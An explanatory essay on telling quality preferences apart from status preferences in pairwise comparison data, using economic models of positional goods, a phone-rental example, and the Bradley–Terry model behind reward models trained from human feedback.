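# Separating quality preferences from status preferences in pairwise comparison data

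## What are quality and status preferences, and what is a pairwise label?

Pairwise comparison measures preferences by asking a person to pick one of two options. Economists use it to find out what buyers value. Companies that build AI systems ask people which of two machine-written answers is better, then train the system to give answers like the ones people prefer. A pairwise label records which option a rater picked, but not why. The label is the same whether she liked the option's quality or what it does for her standing among other people.

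Suppose someone applying for a job asks a chatbot for a cover letter, gets two drafts and clicks on the one she prefers. She might click on draft A for any of three reasons. It might be clearer than draft B, giving her relevant experience in the first two sentences where B takes half a page to reach it. Or A might sound more prestigious, like the letters she imagines people from better universities send, and she likes seeing her name under it. Or she may expect most other applicants to send something close to B, and think A would beat their letters.

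Cover letters on Freelancer.com, an online platform where employers post small jobs and freelancers bid for them, show how much of a letter's value can lie outside its text. In the sample used in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), the average job drew about 51 bids, each with a short letter. In April 2023 the platform gave freelancers on some of its paid plans a button that writes the letter for them, and employers could not see who had used it. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimated that before such tools spread, a letter one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. After the tools spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply. *Signaling in the Age of AI* measured tailoring differently, by the overlap in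 keywords between letter and job post, and found that its correlation with callbacks fell by 52% once the button existed.

A well-tailored letter read much the same before and after the mass adoption of language models. But tailoring had once taken effort, and effort had predicted which freelancers would complete the job. Galdin and Silbert found that after the adoption, the letters no longer predicted completion, so at least part of what employers had paid for was evidence about the writer. Although this example isn't about status, it shows that a choice between two texts can depend on something that neither text contains.

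### Quality, position and standing

An intrinsic quality preference is a preference for an option because of its own properties, whatever other people have or think. The applicant who clicks on A for its clarity has one, since she would still have that reason to prefer A if every other applicant's letter became much better overnight. A positional preference is a preference for an option because of how it compares with what other people have. If her preference were positional, the same overnight change could reverse her choice. A status preference is a positional preference concerned with standing, either in other people's eyes or in one's own. The prestigious tone of draft A appeals to her in this way because it sets her apart, which it would no longer do if every applicant's letter had the same tone.

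In *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, Frank (2004) poses a choice that separates quality from position. In World A you earn $110,000 a year and others earn $200,000. In World B you earn $100,000 and others earn $85,000. You can buy 10% more of everything in World A, so someone who cares only about the goods themselves should choose it. A substantial proportion of people say they would choose World B. The choice is hypothetical, and it is not clean evidence of status-seeking. Frank argues that relative spending buys concrete things, because in the United States parents generally need a house of roughly average price to send their children to a school of average quality. A parent could choose World B for the school without caring about rank.

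Preferences about other people's consumption include more than preferences about position. In *Relative Preferences*, the legal scholar McAdams calls them all "other-regarding" and divides them into absolute and relative preferences. Someone who is glad when her family eats well, or sorry when an enemy does, has an absolute preference, because it does not depend on how much she eats herself. A relative preference depends on the ratio between her consumption and other people's. Some people with relative preferences want to be first by any margin, some want the largest possible lead, and others want only to avoid last place or to reach the average.

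These differences matter for any formal account because they change what a person measures an option against. The reference level is the quality against which a person judges an option, such as the average on offer or the average that others own. A utility function gives each option a number for how much a person values it, and its comparison term is the part that depends on the gap between the option's quality and the reference level. If an applicant's letter rates 7 out of 10 and the average letter rates 5, the gap is 2. If all the other applicants then improve their letters to 7, the gap falls to zero, even though the first applicant's letter hasn't changed.

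People need an audience, real or imagined, to gain status in others' eyes. Heffetz, who studies how visible people's spending is to others, contrasts a costly diamond with a costly life-insurance policy. Frank, in *The Demand for Unobservable and Other Nonpositional Goods*, makes the same point with cars, which our acquaintances can see, and insurance, which they cannot. A purchase that nobody notices can still raise the buyer's status in her own eyes if she knows roughly what others have and compares herself with them.

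In the extreme case, people prefer an option for its status alone, with no difference in quality. *Veblen Effects in a Theory of Conspicuous Consumption* (Hodrick and Bernheim, 1996) presents a model in which luxury brands that are "not intrinsically superior" to budget brands can, under certain conditions, sell at higher prices to consumers who want to advertise their wealth. Most real choices are probably more mixed. For example, an expensive watch may confer status and also keep better time.

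### Motives that resemble status

Several other motives produce choices that look positional or status-driven from outside. One is contrast with the other option, as when a mediocre letter looks good beside a bad one. Frank describes a familiar psychology experiment in which people see two vertical lines of equal length and confidently call one longer because it fills more of the gap between two horizontal lines. Similarly, a day of 60 degrees Fahrenheit (about 16 °C) counts as cold in Havana in November and as warm in Helsinki in March. Every pairwise comparison includes another option, so contrast could affect any label. Contrast differs from a positional preference because the rater judges the letter against draft B rather than against what other applicants have, so the effect would occur even if the rater were the only applicant in the world.

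Frank uses these examples to argue that concern with relative income comes from the same need for local context as any other evaluative judgment, and that it is a mistake to treat it as a frailty. If he is right, contrast and positional concern may share much of their psychology. The definitions still separate them, because contrast depends on what is on the screen and positional concern depends on what people have.

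Another motive for choosing a popular option is that other people's choices are evidence of its quality. A visitor to an unfamiliar town who passes an empty restaurant and enters a full one may not care about being seen there. The crowd is her best evidence about the food, and she would ignore it if she had already eaten at both places. Employers on Freelancer.com seem to have done something similar. Cui and colleagues found that as letters became less informative, the correlation between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score rose by 22%. The platform computes that score from the number and strength of past reviews. An employer who follows the reviews wants good work and relies on other people's judgments to find it. Those judgments change her belief about quality without changing how much she values it. An analyst who saw only that the popular option kept winning could easily mistake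 this for a taste for prestige.

Status preferences are hardest to distinguish from other preferences in contests that reward only rank. Frank gives the example of job interviews, where looking good means looking better than the other candidates. If they buy expensive suits, a candidate who wants the job has to match them. Her preference for the better suit is positional by the definitions above, since it depends on what the others wear. But it need not be a status preference, because McAdams is concerned with people who seek relative position "as an end in itself", and she wants a job. The same is true of the applicant who clicks on draft A because it would beat the other applicants' letters. If the employer had a job for everyone who applied, she would no longer need to think about those letters, but an applicant who enjoys outranking people would still care how hers compared.

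A single choice can also have mixed motives. Frank discusses the wine a guest takes to a colleague's dinner. Many wines under $10 are excellent, yet newspaper columnists advised spending about $30. The guest cares how the wine tastes and also how the host will interpret the gift, since a bottle that is cheap by current standards might suggest that the friendship matters little. That interpretation depends on what other guests usually bring, so the motive is at least partly positional, though a guest who only wants to show regard for the host is hardly seeking rank.

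### Positional goods

The idea that people buy things for status is much older than the term "positional goods", which came from Fred Hirsch in 1976. Adam Smith observed in the eighteenth century, in a passage that Frank quotes, that a day-labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, although the Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen. Thorstein Veblen gave the most famous account in 1899, when he described spending meant to display wealth as "conspicuous consumption". Schneider (2007), in *The Nature, History and Significance of the Concept of Positional Goods*, names Smith and Veblen among about fifteen earlier writers who may have anticipated Hirsch's concept, and argues that Hirsch's successors, including Frank, each redefined it to support their own arguments.

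Hirsch's formulation covered anything whose supply is fixed, by nature or by social arrangement, and anything that crowding spoils. High office qualifies, since a country has only one president at a time, and so does a plot of land by a lake. Schneider reads him as thinking chiefly of goods that raise the status of some owners because only a minority can have them. The broader wording causes trouble because it also includes goods that people may want for reasons unrelated to status. A buyer may want the lakeside plot for the swimming. If she gets it, someone else goes without, but her reason for wanting it has nothing to do with that person. By the definitions used here, she has an intrinsic quality preference for a scarce thing.

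Frank uses the narrower sense, in which a good is positional if its value to the owner depends on how it compares with other goods of the same kind. This is the useful sense for pairwise labels on AI outputs. A chatbot can write as many cover letters as people ask for, so their supply isn't fixed, but a letter can still be worth less to its sender once everyone else has one as good.

Her loss in that case is a positional externality, meaning a loss one person suffers when another person's gain raises the reference level. If all of Frank's interview candidates spend more on suits, each has less money and the same chance of getting the job as before. The figures from Freelancer.com loosely fit this pattern. Cui and colleagues estimated that access to the letter-writing button raised a freelancer's probability of a callback by 5.2%, but they detected no change in interviewing or hiring across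 the market. They warn that the 5.2% estimate is not robust and that the market-wide result is preliminary.

### From picks to scores

People do not choose with perfect consistency. The same rater may prefer A on Monday and B on Thursday, and two raters with similar tastes will disagree about some pairs. Economists deal with this through random utility. They suppose that the value of an option to a person on a given occasion is the sum of a stable score, R, and a random part that varies from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever option has the higher total at that moment. A has the higher total whenever the random part favours B by less than A's lead in score. With one convenient assumption about the random parts (that they are independent and follow what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution), the difference between them follows a logistic curve, and the probability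 of preferring A comes out as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named for a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If draft A has a score of 2 and draft B a score of 1, the gap is 1 and the model gives A a probability of 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the formula is the same as the binary logit economists have long fitted to consumers' choices. He traces the methods that now train language models back to Daniel McFadden's work on such choices in the 1970s.

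A reward model is trained, usually on pairwise labels, to score AI outputs, and the AI is then trained further to produce outputs that score higher. In Rawat's notation, each training record has three parts: a context, such as the user's request, the output the rater preferred, and the output the rater rejected. The reward model, typically a neural network, takes the context and one output and returns a number. At the start of training, these numbers mean little. For each record, developers subtract the loser's score from the winner's and put the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability of the rater's choice under the current scores. The penalty for that record is the negative logarithm of this probability. If the winner scores 1 point higher than the loser, the penalty is about 0.31, and if it scores 1 point lower, the penalty is about 1.31. Developers then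 adjust the network's parameters over many thousands of records to minimize the average penalty, which raises winners' scores relative to losers'.

Once the reward model's scores fit the labels well, developers freeze the model and use it in place of the raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model to raise its scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. With it, developers don't need a formula for a good answer, which nobody knows how to write.

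*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the labels as coming from many crowdworkers, and regards a reward model more as a target for optimisation than as an accurate picture of human values. It also mentions a long-standing view among a minority of economists that preferences are prohibitively hard to measure, because people have preferences about their own preferences and about each other's. The paper notes that RLHF does not reflect this view. RLHF assumes that a single number per answer is enough, and a rater who likes clear prose and a rater who likes to look distinguished both affect the same number.

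### When different motives leave the same record

Suppose a neighbour buys coffee every weekday at the café beside the station. She may love the coffee, or she may only like not having to walk any further. Ten years of receipts would not settle which, because both explanations predict a purchase every weekday. Economists call this observational equivalence, meaning that two different models predict exactly the same data. Identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine the quantity of interest, here how much of her loyalty is due to the coffee itself. Rawat calls identification the defining challenge for economists who work with observed behaviour. It differs from the problem of having too few observations, which more receipts would fix.

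Receipts recorded under different conditions would help. Suppose the café moves two streets away from the station. If she still goes, the coffee must have mattered to her, and if she stops, convenience was a large reason for her visits. This inference depends on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that a condition changes one source of preference and leaves the other unchanged. Here, the move must change only her walk. If the café also switched to cheaper beans when it moved, her absence would be as hard to interpret as her regular visits were.

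Similarly, a model in which buyers judge goods against a reference level can imply the same purchases as a model in which they seek status. The applicant with her two drafts is in the same position as the neighbour, except that her choice is recorded as a click instead of a receipt. When raters prefer one answer to another, how much of the preference is for the answer itself, and how much is for the status it brings? What evidence could separate the two? What does a reward model learn if nobody separates them?

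## Why can a relative-comparison model of demand be the same as a status-seeking model?

A shop rents out two phones by the month. Reviewers rate one 8 out of 10 and the other 6, and the better phone costs $2 a month more. Most customers take the better one. Perhaps they judge a phone against the others in the shop, and a 6 seems shabby beside an 8. Or perhaps they judge it against the phones their friends carry and don't want to fall behind. These motives are different, but an economist who writes them as utility functions gets the same formula for both, with one variable standing for the quality of the shop's phones in the first case and of friends' phones in the second.

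### The two utility functions

In the comparison model, the value of a phone to a customer, in dollars a month after she has paid for it, is

U = a·q + b·g(q − r) − p

Here q is the phone's quality, p is its price, and a is what she would pay for one more point of quality for its own sake. The reference level r is the average quality on offer. The function g converts the gap q − r into a gain or a loss. It is zero when there is no gap, and it rises as the phone gets better. The weight she puts on that gain or loss is b, so the comparison term is b·g(q − r).

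In the status model, she compares her phone with what other people have:

V = a·q + b·g(q − m) − p

where m is the average quality that others own. Everything else is the same.

If r equals m, then U equals V for every phone, and a customer who picks the phone with the higher value picks the same one under either model. The models still agree if her choices vary randomly, because the random variation is added to equal scores. So if r and m are equal in every situation an analyst has observed, the two models predict the same demand, and more data from such situations will never distinguish the models.

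The condition often holds roughly. In a settled market, the average on offer is the same as the average people carry if it counts each phone as many times as customers rent it. The condition can fail if the average counts each phone in the shop once, because r then stays at 7 even when every customer has the 8.

Economists have noticed related equivalences. Truyts (2010), in *Social Status in Economic Theory*, reports Postlewaite's argument that a utility function that includes status can be shorthand for a model in which people want status only for what it gets them, such as better partners or jobs. Nobody appears to have published the equivalence above for AI products, although deriving it takes little more than a substitution.

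### When the reference level cancels

Suppose g is linear, so that g(q − r) is simply q − r. The better phone's value minus the worse phone's value is then

(a + b)(8 − 6) − 2

and r has disappeared. It lowers the value of both phones by b·r, and a choice between them depends only on the difference. An analyst can work out the sum a + b from enough choices at different prices, but not how the sum divides. In this case r and m don't even need to coincide. A customer who compares phones with a display averaging 7 and a customer who compares them with friends' phones averaging 3 will choose alike if they have the same a + b.

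In the demand model in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), businesses value each AI model at θ·ln K minus its price, plus a random part. K is the AI model's accumulated capability, and θ measures how sensitive users are to it. An AI model's market share is K^θ·exp(−price), divided by the sum of the same expression over all AI models on sale. Splitting θ into a + b, with b applying only to an AI model's lead over the average capability K̄, multiplies every AI model's expression by the same factor, K̄^(−b), which cancels. If θ is 2, the market shares are the same whether users want capability purely for itself or put half the weight on being ahead of the average.

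### When it matters

The cancelling stops if customers have another option that escapes the comparison. Suppose a customer can rent no phone at all, and that doing without has a value of zero whatever other people own. With linear g, she rents a phone when

(a + b)·q − b·r − p

is above zero. Each extra point on r now lowers the value of every phone by b, and some customers stop renting. If r rises by a point and a price cut of 50 cents exactly brings them back, then b is 0.5.

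This works only if people without phones escape the comparison. Deltas and Zacharias (2018), in *Product Proliferation and Pricing in a Market with Positional Effects*, assume the opposite. People in their model gain from every person who has a worse product and lose from every person who has a better one, with a strength λ that is the same for everyone, and owning nothing counts as owning the worst version. With one product on sale, a person who buys it gains λ times the share of people without it, and a person who abstains loses λ times the share who have it. The two shares add up to 1, so the comparison adds exactly λ to the value of buying, however many others buy. Deltas and Zacharias call this "isomorphic to a uniform increase in the utility of purchasing the product". A buyer who doesn't care what anyone else has, but who values having any phone at λ because she might need to call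 an ambulance, would behave in the same way. They contrast their model with earlier work by Lambertini and Orsini, in which people who don't buy the product are not worse off when others do, so the value of buying depends on how many others buy.

A non-linear g also makes the difference in value between the two phones depend on r. Suppose that falling short of the reference level counts twice as much as exceeding it by the same amount, and that a is 1 and b is 0.5. When r is 6, the better phone is worth $3 more to the buyer than the worse one: $2 for its quality and $1 for being two points ahead instead of level. When r is 8, the same upgrade is worth $4: $2 for quality and $2 for being level instead of two points behind.

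An analyst has to know the shape of g, in this case that shortfalls count double, to work back from that dollar to b = 0.5. The same choices also fit a customer with a = 1.5 who gets nothing from being ahead and loses 50 cents for each point she is behind. In general, the analyst can move a linear part of the comparison into the value of a without changing any predicted choice between phones, as in the fully linear case.

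Even when a change in r shows that some comparison matters, it doesn't show what people compare with. If the shop stops stocking the worse phone, the average quality of the phones on display rises, and the average quality of the phones people carry soon rises too. Each phone a customer has owned may also have been better than the last. The economist Philip Trammell describes a similar overlap in a talk on economic growth. An extra dollar may keep more of its value as a person gets richer because other people are getting richer too, because she is getting used to having more, or because there are new products to spend it on. Trammell notes in *New Products and Long Term Welfare* that each of these could help explain why people seem more averse to risk than to having unequal amounts in different years.

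It also matters whose possessions enter the average. Ghiglino and Langtry (2026), in *Status substitution and conspicuous consumption*, try to reconcile two findings that look contradictory. Among Americans with the same long-run income, those whose racial group has a higher average income in their state buy fewer visible goods. But people buy more when their neighbours' incomes rise. Models in which people spend to signal that they are richer than others explain only the first finding, since a person whose group gets richer has fewer people below her to outdo, while models in which people keep up with average consumption explain only the second.

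Ghiglino and Langtry's solution has two reference levels. People feel pressure to conform to close contacts in their group, and they draw status from their group's average consumption relative to other groups. When the whole group spends more, its status rises and each member has less to gain from her own spending. Data on how people respond to different reference groups can therefore rule out some models of status. But a single term in this model can capture both the intrinsic utility and the individual status that a person gets from her own consumption, so the split between a and b remains unknown.

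### Distance and rank

In the status model above, status is a distance from the average. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins 2021) derives this as a special case of a more general model, in which a person can give different weights to her average distance below the people who spend more than she does on visible goods and her average distance above the people who spend less. She might mind being behind without enjoying being ahead, or even dislike being ahead out of guilt. If she minds being a dollar behind exactly as much as she enjoys being a dollar ahead, the two distances combine into α(x − μ), where x is her visible spending, μ is the average, and α is the strength of her concern. Economists call this "keeping up with the Joneses".

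Hopkins shows that the effect on behaviour depends on how status is combined with the rest of utility. If status is added as a separate term, a concern for it makes a person spend more on visible goods, but other people's spending lowers her welfare without changing what she does. In another version, he takes the logarithm of visible spending and status together, so an extra dollar of visible spending is worth more to someone who is further behind. Let α be 0.5, and let a person's income and the average income both be 100. By his formula, she spends 60 on visible goods, compared with 50 if she had no concern for status. If the average income rises to 200 and hers stays at 100, she spends 70.

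Other economists define status as rank. In Frank's formal model, which Truyts sets out, a person's utility depends on how much she has of two goods and on her rank in one of them. Rank needs a rule for ties. If it is the share of people who have no more than she does, everyone has the highest possible rank when everyone owns the same thing. To avoid this, Hopkins and Kornienko averaged the share who have strictly less and the share who have no more, with adjustable weights. *Allocating Positional Goods* (Xiao 2026) places Frank, Robson, and Hopkins and Kornienko in the same line of theory and uses equal weights, which makes a person's status the share of people below her plus half the share level with her. If 10% of people buy the only product on sale, each buyer's status is 0.95. If everyone buys it, each has a status of 0.5.

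A person's distance from the average can change while their rank stays the same. If the manufacturer raises the 8 to a 10 and the same people keep it, the people with the 6 fall further below the average but keep their rank. Some evidence favours distance. Hopkins points to studies in which the spending of the rich affects everyone else's, whereas rank models in effect assume that people compare themselves only with those below them. In *The Joneses Visit an Economics Lab* (2026), players divided their income between money and a visible good whose only benefit came from social comparison, which amounts to setting a at zero. Models in which people aim for a particular rank predict that players will buy just a little more of the good than a peer does, but few players did so.

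When status means rank, a preference for status can be indistinguishable from a preference for quality. In Deltas and Zacharias's model, a person who upgrades from the standard version to the premium one overtakes the people who own the standard version and draws level with those who own the premium. Her gain is λ times the share of people who own either version. If everyone owns one or the other, the gain is always λ, so a taste for outranking people looks exactly like a fixed extra value placed on the better product. If half the population owns neither, the gain is λ/2, and it grows as more people enter the market. A buyer who cares only about quality would not pay more for the upgrade because more people had entered the market.

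### The same purchases with different welfare

In the example with two phones and linear g, Ruth cares only about quality (a = 1.5, b = 0), while Maya also compares her phone with other people's (a = 1, b = 0.5). The phones are two points apart and a + b = 1.5 for both women, so the better phone is worth $3 a month more to each of them. It costs $2 more, so both rent it, and each gains $1 if nobody else changes phones.

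Suppose everyone in a town switches from the worse phone to the better one, so that the average quality owned rises from 6 to 8. In a town of Ruths, each person gets $3 worth of extra quality for $2 and gains $1. In a town of Mayas, each person gets $2 worth of extra quality for $2. The comparison term is zero before and after the switch because everyone owns the same phone, so nobody gains anything. If people instead have a = 0.5 and b = 1, each gets $1 worth of extra quality for $2 and loses $1. Still, none of them would switch back alone, because they would save $2 but lose $1 in quality and $2 in comparison with their neighbours.

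The rental records in the three towns would be identical. Each person's net gain when everyone switches is 2a − 2, but we can infer only that a + b is 1.5 from the records. If neither a nor b is negative, the result for each person could be anywhere from a $2 loss to a $1 gain. These figures treat the price as a cost to customers. If the better phone costs no more to supply, the extra $2 is profit for the shop's owner, not a loss to society as a whole.

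Changing everyone's phone at once isolates a because it leaves each person's position unchanged. Trammell uses the same method in his talk to ask how well off people could become by having more horses, in a society where horses are the only consumption good. Someone with a million horses might enjoy ranking above everyone else, so he multiplies everyone's horses equally and considers a person who stays in the middle class. A customer in a shop changes only her own phone, so her choice always mixes a with b.

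The same conflict over welfare arises in Deltas and Zacharias's product model, where the seller sets the price. A single firm sells a product whose extra copies cost nothing to make, and buyers differ in how much they value quality. For a product of quality 4, their formulas imply that the firm charges 2 and sells to half the population if buyers have no positional preferences. If λ is 1, it charges 2.5 and sells to 62.5%. The firm would do the same if λ were an ordinary benefit of ownership, and buyers' total surplus (the value they receive minus what they pay) would then rise from 0.50 to 0.78. If the benefit is positional, the surplus falls to 0.16, because the gains to people who are ahead cancel the losses to people who are behind, leaving only the value buyers place on quality, minus a higher price.

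Deltas and Zacharias also let the firm choose the quality and number of versions. As positional preferences get stronger, the firm lowers the quality of a single product and may eventually replace it with a premium version and a standard one. If the number of versions is fixed, consumers are worse off. Even the few who have no positional preferences are worse off, because prices generally rise and quality does not. But if positional preferences lead the firm to add a second version of sufficiently high quality, total consumer surplus can rise.

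In the basic model, the firm sells more than one version only if buyers have positional preferences. But the model deliberately excludes the usual reasons for selling several versions, such as differences in production cost, so a real firm's product range is weak evidence that its buyers have such preferences.

Observational equivalence doesn't always undermine conclusions about welfare. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (2026) studies buyers who may never consider some of the options. Every model of such buyers in the class it studies predicts the same choices as another model in which buyers consider every option but have different preferences. The two models also imply the same compensating variation, the payment that would make up for a change in what the market offers. An analyst who wants only that figure doesn't need to know which model is true. The two phones are a harder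 case because a rise in the average owned can hurt Maya without changing any of her choices, so choice data wouldn't show the harm.

### What the comparison term might be

So far Maya's comparison with other people has counted as part of her welfare, but it might instead be a bias in how she chooses. Suppose the better phone impresses her only because it sits beside the worse one. At home there is nothing beside it, and she has paid $2 for $2 worth of quality. Because of the bias, she doesn't get the $1 gain she expected, but she still has no reason to mind what her neighbours rent.

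The comparison could also affect how much she enjoys a phone, without involving status. She might enjoy a 6 less once she knows that an 8 exists. She would then be worse off when the shop starts offering a better phone, even if nobody she knows rents it. If she cares about status, she is worse off when other people get the better phone.

Choice and experience can also differ in the opposite direction. Truyts describes a survey by Tversky and Griffin about two jobs at magazines. One paid $35,000 where colleagues earned $38,000, and the other paid $33,000 where colleagues earned $30,000. When asked to choose, 85% took the higher salary. In a separate group, 64% thought they would be happier in the job where they earned more than their colleagues. The answers are hypothetical, and people may mispredict their happiness, but the results suggest that b may be larger when people predict how they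 will feel than when they choose.

More radically, people may compare how well off they are rather than what they own. In *A pure hedonic theory of utility and status* (2019), Courty and Engineer divide a person's utility into two parts. Her primary utility comes from things such as goods and leisure. Her status utility depends on the difference between her total utility and that of the people she compares herself with. Their totals depend in turn on hers, so each comparison affects the others. Suppose two people have primary utilities of 10 and 6, and each person's status utility is a quarter of the difference between their own total and the other's. Their total utilities are then 12 and 4, so the gap between them doubles from 4 to 8.

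Status of this kind doesn't change what anyone buys, provided that the comparisons are not too intense. A person can raise her standing only by raising her own primary utility, which she wanted to do anyway. Courty and Engineer conclude that their theory has very different implications for welfare from other theories of status, even when simplified versions of the models look observationally equivalent. Frank and others have argued that governments could tax the harm from comparisons. In Courty and Engineer's theory, comparisons can make people much less happy without distorting what they buy, so such a tax would have no distortion to correct. However, in the cases they consider most relevant, policies that reduce inequality raise average utility.

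The table applies these accounts to a customer whose choices show a + b = 1.5 and lists her gain or loss in dollars a month. For Courty and Engineer's theory, a is 1.5 and she adds a third of the difference between her total utility and the average of everyone else's.

| Account of her choice | She switches alone | Everyone switches | Everyone else switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic quality (a = 1.5) | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0 |
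| Bias in choosing (a = 1, b = 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Status from the phone (a = 1, b = 0.5) | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Status from utility (Courty and Engineer) | +1.50 | +1.00 | −0.50 |

A bias and a concern for status give the same result when everyone switches, but they call for different remedies. Trying the phone at home before paying would help a customer with a bias, but not one who wants to keep up with her neighbours. It is hard to know how common status from utility is. People can see a neighbour's phone much more easily than her happiness, which is some reason to expect comparisons of possessions to be more common.

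### Where the equivalence breaks

The comparison model and the status model make different predictions when the average on offer changes but the average owned does not, or vice versa.

An announcement alone can change the average on offer. Suppose the shop has only the phone rated 6, at $5.50 a month, and Maya's alternative is no phone, which has a value of zero. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the phone is worth 50 cents a month to her after subtracting the price. The shop then announces a phone rated 10 for next month. If she judges phones against the average on offer and counts the new one, r rises from 6 to 8. This lowers the net value of her phone by $1, to minus 50 cents, so she hands it back. If she judges phones against what other people own, she keeps hers, because nobody has the new phone yet.

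Deltas and Zacharias motivate their model with the example that consumers happy with the latest iPhone might be less happy buying it once a new version appears. This fits a model in which consumers compare the phone with the products on offer, since the new version would then matter from the day it launched. But Deltas and Zacharias's formula counts owners, so a new version has no effect until someone buys it.

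Real announcements are harder to interpret, because people who expect a better phone soon delay buying one they would keep for years, and someone who cares about status may be thinking of what her friends will own next year. Renting phones by the month removes most of that problem, though she might also learn from the announcement that her current phone is out of date. If g is linear and she has to choose one of the phones already in the shop, the announcement won't change her choice under either model.

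A change in who may buy, by contrast, alters what others own but not the range in the shop. Suppose the shop stocks both phones but rents the better one only to business customers, who are 10% of the town, and everyone else has the worse one. The average owned is 6.2. The shop then opens the better phone to everyone, the share of people who have it rises to 60%, and the average owned rises to 7.2. A business customer who compares her phone with the shop's range has no reason to value it less. If she has Maya's weights and compares it with what others own, it is worth 50 cents a month less to her, and she may now give it up if she was already close to doing so. Experimenters have used changes of this kind to look for status preferences.

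A clear response to what other people own does not prove that buyers care about status. Deltas and Zacharias give the example of personal computers. Software firms write for the machines most people have, so when other people buy faster computers, new programs run badly on the old ones. The owner of an old computer loses from her neighbours' upgrades whether or not she cares about her standing, and even if she never finds out that they upgraded.

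## What can pairwise labels identify on their own?

Pairwise labels contain less information than the phone shop's rental records, which are themselves not enough to separate quality from status. The rental records include prices, and the shop's customers can leave without renting anything. The applicant comparing two cover letters pays nothing for the one she picks, and the interface usually makes her pick one.

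Suppose her score for a draft is the sum of two parts,

R = v + s

where v is what the draft's own properties are worth to her and s is what she expects it to do for her standing. Suppose also that the Bradley–Terry model is true, so that the gap in R between two drafts determines how often she picks each of them.

### Why more labels do not help

If a rater picks draft A over draft B with probability P, then under Bradley–Terry the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal R(A) − R(B), the gap between the drafts' scores. With unlimited labels, an analyst learns P, and therefore the gap, for every pair the rater compares. The analyst can give one draft a score of zero and work out the others from the gaps, going through intermediate drafts when the rater never compared two directly. Adding 10 to every score leaves every gap the same, so labels determine R only up to a constant. Each prompt has its own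 constant, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt.

The psychologist Duncan Luce derived this kind of score in 1959 from two assumptions. Every option must have some chance of winning, and the odds between two options must not depend on which other options are available (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021, *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery*). Under these assumptions, the score is unique up to an added constant.

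If we add any function h that gives each draft a number to the quality part v, and subtract it from the status part s, their sum R doesn't change. Every choice probability stays the same, so any set of labels, however large, is exactly as likely under v + h and s − h as under v and s. Since h can be any such function, the labels are consistent with every possible ranking of the drafts by quality. This holds for any model in which v and s affect choices only through their sum, including models that don't use the logistic curve.

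Suppose a plain draft has v = 1.0 and s = 0, and a grand draft has v = 0.5 and s = 1.0. Their scores are 1.0 and 1.5, so the grand draft wins 62% of comparisons. Now set h, the amount moved from status to quality, to 0 for the plain draft and 1.0 for the grand one. Quality becomes 1.0 and 1.5, status becomes zero for both, and the grand draft still wins 62%. Under the original values, the plain draft is better but the labeler often rejects it for the sake of her standing, whereas under the new values the grand draft is better and standing has no effect. If h is instead 0.5 for the grand draft, the two drafts are equally good and the win rate is still 62%.

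A million comparisons of these drafts would estimate the gap in R to within about 0.004, but they would not narrow the range of possible gaps in quality. Only an assumption from outside the labels can do that. For example, if an analyst knew that standing never shifts a gap in R by more than 0.3, at least 0.2 of the grand draft's 0.5 lead would have to come from quality.

The closest published result concerns attention rather than status. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models raters who have a true valuation of each answer but also "defaults", such as a liking for familiar formats or short answers. If a default adds a fixed amount to each answer's score, Bradley–Terry fits the labels perfectly and the fitted score includes the default. Replacing the default with s gives the result above. Xing also shows that no statistical method can generally separate true valuation,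 attention and defaults using labels collected without varying the conditions.

### What both drafts share

Anything that adds the same amount to both scores does not affect the label. If status is linear, that includes m, the average quality of other applicants' letters, just as the reference level cancelled with the two phones. In that case, if every other applicant's letter improves by three points, the rater may feel much worse about her chances, but she will make the same choices. The analyst could learn from Maya returning her phone when it fell behind, but a rater with no "neither" button has no similar way to reject both letters.

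If the comparison term is curved instead, m no longer cancels, but pairwise labels still can't identify its effect unless m varies. When every rater judges against the same average, its effect on a given draft is the same for every rater and becomes part of R.

The rater's mood, the reputation of the chatbot that wrote both drafts, and any pride she takes in being asked for her opinion are the same for both options, so they don't explain why she prefers one. Status can affect a label only through something that differs between the options, such as a prestige cue. One draft might allude to a famous university, for example, or use vocabulary that she associates with successful people.

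The same imagined audience would read whichever draft she picks, so it can affect her choice only less directly, by changing how much a cue is worth to her. Let s be k times a draft's prestige, which is 0 for the plain draft and 1 for the grand one, and let k depend on who she imagines reading it. The grand draft wins 62% of comparisons when k = 1, as before, and 38% when k = 0. But k is a property of the situation, and we can't identify it from labels collected in only one situation.

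Measuring status cues does not by itself separate status from quality. If formal vocabulary differs between enough pairs of drafts, and doesn't always come with some other feature, regression can estimate how much it adds to a draft's chance of winning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, makes the general point that pairwise data identify only the directions that affect differences in reward, and formal vocabulary is one of those directions. But its weight is a weight in R, and some raters like formal words because they are precise, so the weight can include a preference for quality as well as for status.

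### Steeper choices

Contrast between the drafts can also affect labels without changing which draft is ahead. Suppose that seeing two drafts side by side makes the gap between them look 50% larger. The log-odds for the grand draft rise from 0.5 to 0.75, and it wins 68% of comparisons instead of 62%. The curve that relates scores to choices becomes steeper.

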